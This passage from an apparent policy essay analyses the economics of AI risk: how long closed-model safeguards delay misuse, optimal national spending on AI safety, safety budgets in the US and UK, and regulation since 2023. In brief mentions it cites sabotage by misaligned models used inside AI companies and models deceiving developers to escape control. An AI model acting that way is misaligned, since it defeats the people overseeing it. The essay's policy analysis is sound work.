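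Safeguards on the best closed models therefore mostly delay misuse. Suppose a new model, without safeguards, would let criminals do £100 million of damage a month, and an equally capable open model arrives later and lets them do the same. The table shows the total damage over two years.

| Share of misuse that the closed model's safeguards prevent | Damage if the open model arrives after 6.5 months | Damage if it arrives after 3 months |
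|---|---|---|
| None | £2,400 million | £2,400 million |
| 90% | £1,815 million | £2,130 million |
| 99% | £1,757 million | £2,103 million |
| 100% | £1,750 million | £2,100 million |

With a gap of six and a half months, even perfect safeguards prevent only 27 per cent of the damage, and moving from 90 to 99 per cent adds less than 3 percentage points. A developer that counted everyone's losses might reasonably stop well short of perfect safeguards. The calculation assumes that defenders don't use the extra time. If they use it to repair their software, the open model will do less damage when it arrives, although the repair record of Project Glasswing suggests that half a year isn't long enough to fix most of the flaws AI finds. The table also understates the value of delaying a catastrophe, since six months is worth a great deal when the threat is an engineered pandemic that nobody has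 prepared for.

Open models can already do real damage. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and that the attacks required only one click from the victim. When the NCSC reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks in November, it described attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models.

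Open models also help defenders. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, reconsidered their risk in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after a wave of serious flaws came to light in October. He guesses that more people and money have gone into repairing the internet's software, and he treats reports of overstretched response teams as a sign that the system is working. He may be right, though repairs only help the people who install them.

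### Who bears the loss

Filters block some legitimate customers and delayed releases lose sales to competitors, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The own-loss view therefore predicts that developers will invest too little in safeguards. Anthropic describes a similar conflict in its own case, saying that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

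Developers bear some of the loss themselves. As after a data breach, they can lose customers and face lawsuits, and they can also lose employees to other companies. Amodei thinks competition for staff is a powerful influence. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this a few times. If he is right, this competition makes developers pay attention to other people's losses. But this is his own account of a strategy he designed, and the strategy works only for practices that recruits can see and care about.

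The view also helps to explain which safeguards developers choose. Holding back Claude Mythos Preview cost Anthropic sales but left the company free to use the model itself. Limits on internal use would hurt the company more, because METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI helping with research. Yet Anthropic's policy says that, for now, the risk of sabotage by misaligned models is probably greatest for those used extensively inside AI companies. A pause on releases does little to reduce that risk. The developer gets the benefit of faster research, while nearly everyone a catastrophe would harm is outside the company.

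## Government action and spending on AI risk

Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm have no say in how developers operate, but many can vote. Governments can make developers take precautions and can pay for defences that no single company would buy. They are also the closest real equivalent of the country MacAskill imagined, which acts as one decision-maker and counts the losses of all its citizens.

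### How much a country should spend

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what such a country would pay. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million. At that value, a safety rule that costs 10,000 people $1,000 each is worth having if it prevents one death among them, and avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

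That would be the right price only if money could remove the whole risk. Jones allows for spending that works less well with this rule:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of national income spent on reducing the risk, and *δ* is the chance of extinction. *V* is the value of an average person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. Finally, *η* is the effectiveness of spending, or the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum, and he assumes a 1 per cent risk over the next two decades:

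0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

The country should therefore spend about 1.8 per cent of its income every year, or 0.18 per cent if the spending were a tenth as effective.

In the full model, the effectiveness of spending depends on how much the country has already spent. Jones's main case assumes that the danger arrives once, after ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's income would remove half of that avoidable part. The table shows the best policy at different levels of risk.

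| Chance of extinction without spending | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP | Chance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

Even this ideal planner doesn't increase its spending in proportion to the risk. Under the model's formula, it spends nothing until the risk reaches about 0.25 per cent, and then its spending climbs steeply. When the risk doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, spending rises by less than half, an elasticity of about 0.55. The remaining risk grows with each row, so the sufficiency claim fails even though the planner has made no mistake.

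The best share of GDP to spend on reducing AI risk depends heavily on how much risk the spending removes. If spending a year's income would remove only a fifth of the avoidable risk, the best share falls from 15.8 to 7.2 per cent. If it would remove only a tenth, the best share is zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with widely varying assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of them. These results depend on the ranges he chose, and nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of spending reduces the risk.

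Jones uses Covid-19 as a check. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, so he thinks a comparable effort against a larger risk is reasonable. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that 4 per cent may not have been the right amount.

He places no value on future generations in his main estimates. Including one future generation the size of the present population raises the optimal share in his main case from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on catastrophic risks.

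### Whether richer countries buy more safety

Economic growth might eventually lead people to spend enough on safety to reduce existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) write in *Existential Risk and Growth* that "safety is a luxury". As people get richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their lives and staying alive becomes worth more, so they should give up a larger share of their income for safety. Risk would then rise with technology at first and later fall, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve.

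In their main model the yearly risk is proportional to

*A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential income that people consume instead of giving up for safety. Their example sets *α* at 1 and *β* at 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level, *x* is one half and the risk falls to 2 × (½)², or half of what it was.

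The result depends on several conditions. Safety measures must be effective enough to outweigh the danger, which in the model means that *β* exceeds *α*. Doubling someone's income must also more than halve the benefit they get from another dollar. Otherwise, a catastrophe is eventually certain, even under the best policy. Finally, governments must choose the best policy or something close to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion.

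This effect is also slow. In their simulation, which starts around 1949, the planner makes no sacrifices for safety for about a century, and the yearly risk keeps rising until about 25 years from now. Growth of 2 per cent a year makes a country only 22 per cent richer in a decade, so growing richer can't do much about a danger that arrives in ten years. AI could make growth much faster, but it might also bring the danger forward. In a 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

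Wealth may also matter less than rivalry. In a 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early version of the paper, Carl Shulman objected that countries that fear being conquered will spend money on war and dangerous technology however rich they are.

### What governments and companies spend

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is the main American body for testing advanced AI. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 financial year, including $55 million for AI work, $10 million of it for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. These figures exclude any testing by defence and intelligence agencies.

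If officials thought the danger had doubled, the proposed increase in CAISI's funding would give an elasticity of about 1.35, which is more than proportional. But NIST lists faster AI innovation and American dominance over foreign competitors as purposes for the money before it lists testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The same budget proposal would cut $707 million from CISA, the agency that sets patching deadlines for the federal government. MeriTalk reports that CISA already had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. The proposed cut is about 40 times the proposed increase for CAISI, so looking only at the AI budget would give the wrong idea of how American defences were changing.

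DSIT planned to give Britain's AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. In October 2026 the government added another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's annual budget by two-thirds. The elasticity of spending with respect to perceived danger would then be about 0.74 if ministers thought the danger had doubled, and 0.22 if they thought it had grown tenfold. Neither estimate counts the access to unreleased models that developers give the institute, which may be worth more to it than the money.

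The increase was part of a package of around £600 million, or roughly 0.02 per cent of British GDP. The largest share goes to biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens (Reuters, *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, 2026). AI cyber defence gets £130 million (Stan, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, 2026). Not all of the package is for defence, since it is also meant to help British AI firms grow (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The total excludes existing government spending on cyber security and public health.

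No reliable current total exists for spending on AI safety research, partly because companies seldom publish their safety budgets. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider his figure a great underestimate of the effort that matters for their argument. The figure leaves out the income people give up because of regulation and much of the work that also protects against smaller disasters.

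By contrast, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from about $410 billion the year before, according to Fortune. The total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, and excludes salaries and all other companies. Some of the computers it pays for will also be used for safety research.

In most of Jones's simulations, the best policy was to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP on reducing AI risk. In the United States that would be about $290 billion a year, some 10,000 times the budget requested for CAISI. Spending missing from this comparison could not plausibly fill the gap. The best defence of such low spending is that money may not yet buy much safety, in which case the best policy in Jones's model is to spend little or nothing. But that is a poor reason to neglect research that might make later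 spending more effective.

### Adapting to AI that already exists

Much of the British package pays for protection against dangerous models, whoever builds them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation and argues that governments need more of it as advanced AI spreads. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government can supervise a few large developers, but supervising everyone who can afford last year's technology would be impractical and undesirable.

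Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. If a terrorist wanted to use AI to attack a power grid, avoidance would mean making the attempt harder or less attractive, for example through international agreements to prosecute attackers. Defence would mean stopping the attempt from doing harm, perhaps with AI tools that protect the grid's computers. Remedy would mean limiting the damage afterwards with spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

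Adaptation measures still work if someone steals a model or removes its safeguards, and they don't prevent beneficial uses of AI. They are weaker against a disaster that leaves nobody able to repair anything. Bernardi and colleagues also note that adaptation can come before or after the harm, and that it usually needs planning. British pedestrians, for example, became safer partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people grew more careful.

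### Rules since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. After President Trump revoked it in January 2025, states took the lead. California passed SB 53, New York passed the RAISE Act and Illinois passed SB 315. These transparency laws require developers to disclose information such as their safety procedures and serious incidents. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but a later executive order gave the federal government a somewhat larger role in AI.

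President Trump's statements on AI risk changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

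After a summit in September, the American government also announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding while requiring very little of either country, but so far neither has made a visible concession.

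The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, the law has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the most serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them from August 2026. Rules for sensitive uses such as hiring were also due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by more than a year. At EU leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI, in November 2026, the Commission's president talked about €30 billion for large computing centres and at least €500 billion for technological independence.

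Matthew Barnett forecast in 2023 that serious regulation would arrive by default and grow stricter as models improved. He was broadly right about Europe and some American states, but he has been wrong so far about federal regulation, as Trump revoked the order that Barnett had cited as evidence. His forecast about rules for uncovering deception runs until 2035, so it is too early to judge. California already requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape their control, but reporting these cases is easier than having to look for deception.

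The "by default" part of Barnett's forecast is harder to judge, because Anthropic supported all three state laws and says it helped to pass them. This support doesn't count against the forecast, which allowed for campaigning, but it makes the laws poor evidence that danger leads to regulation on its own.

### What moved policy

Public concern rose well before AI had done much harm. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 50 per cent in 2025. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Federal policy tightened in 2023 but loosened in 2025 after a change of president, even though public concern had barely changed.

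In Britain, events seem to have mattered more. DSIT planned to let the AI Security Institute's budget fall slightly and then hold it flat for four years, even though models were expected to improve. The extra £120 million came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused security incidents during testing. This fits the view that defensive spending follows harm, but the harm was small, and the government put most of the biosecurity money towards a disaster that hasn't happened. The incidents may have mattered mainly as evidence of what future models could do.

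Rivalry explains more of the American record. Trump accepted guardrails only if they didn't help China, and NIST justified CAISI's larger budget largely by citing competition. A country that loses a technological race bears that loss itself, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other countries. A government that weighs risks this way could take the danger seriously and still build faster. The autumn's events may also have had some effect. Trump called the danger a hoax in September but was discussing it with China's leader two months later. The midterm elections and the wave of AI-assisted hacking came in the same weeks, so it's impossible to say which, if either, changed his tone.

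### Whether to legislate now

In June 2026 Dario Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time for binding rules had come. He writes that Anthropic had until then favoured transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law written in 2023 might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. He thinks binding rules are now justified because Claude Mythos Preview showed that leading models are a real threat to computer security. He expects biological risks and then a loss of control over AI systems to follow, perhaps soon.

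He compares advanced AI to aircraft. He proposes that independent testers check any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. He worries that governments are already at least a year behind, but he doesn't want stricter rules until the dangers justify them.

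This plan would strengthen defences in response to evidence of danger, without waiting for deaths. It works if the evidence arrives early enough, which Barnett also assumed. Amodei's company would have to follow these rules, but so would its competitors, and a company that already does much of the testing would find them easier to follow than a new one would.

Rules are also difficult to write, and a law that stays in force could still miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Both Biden's order and California's law set a threshold of 10^26 operations, the total computing used in training. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the state of the art.

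Opponents think the greater danger is too much regulation. Amodei acknowledges their arguments that officials often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs and that rules can discourage useful inventions. Barnett expected regulation but feared hasty, badly designed rules more than a lack of rules. The technology investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

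About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI could prevent 1 per cent of those deaths and a testing law delayed this by a year, the delay would lead to 30,000 deaths. To save as many lives on average, the law would have to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans by about 0.009 percentage points. Someone who accepts Jones's 1 per cent risk should support the law if it removes at least a hundredth of that risk. For the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, who put the risk at 0.12 per cent, it would have to remove about 7 per cent of the risk. A law that required tests of the wrong models might cause the delay without reducing the risk.
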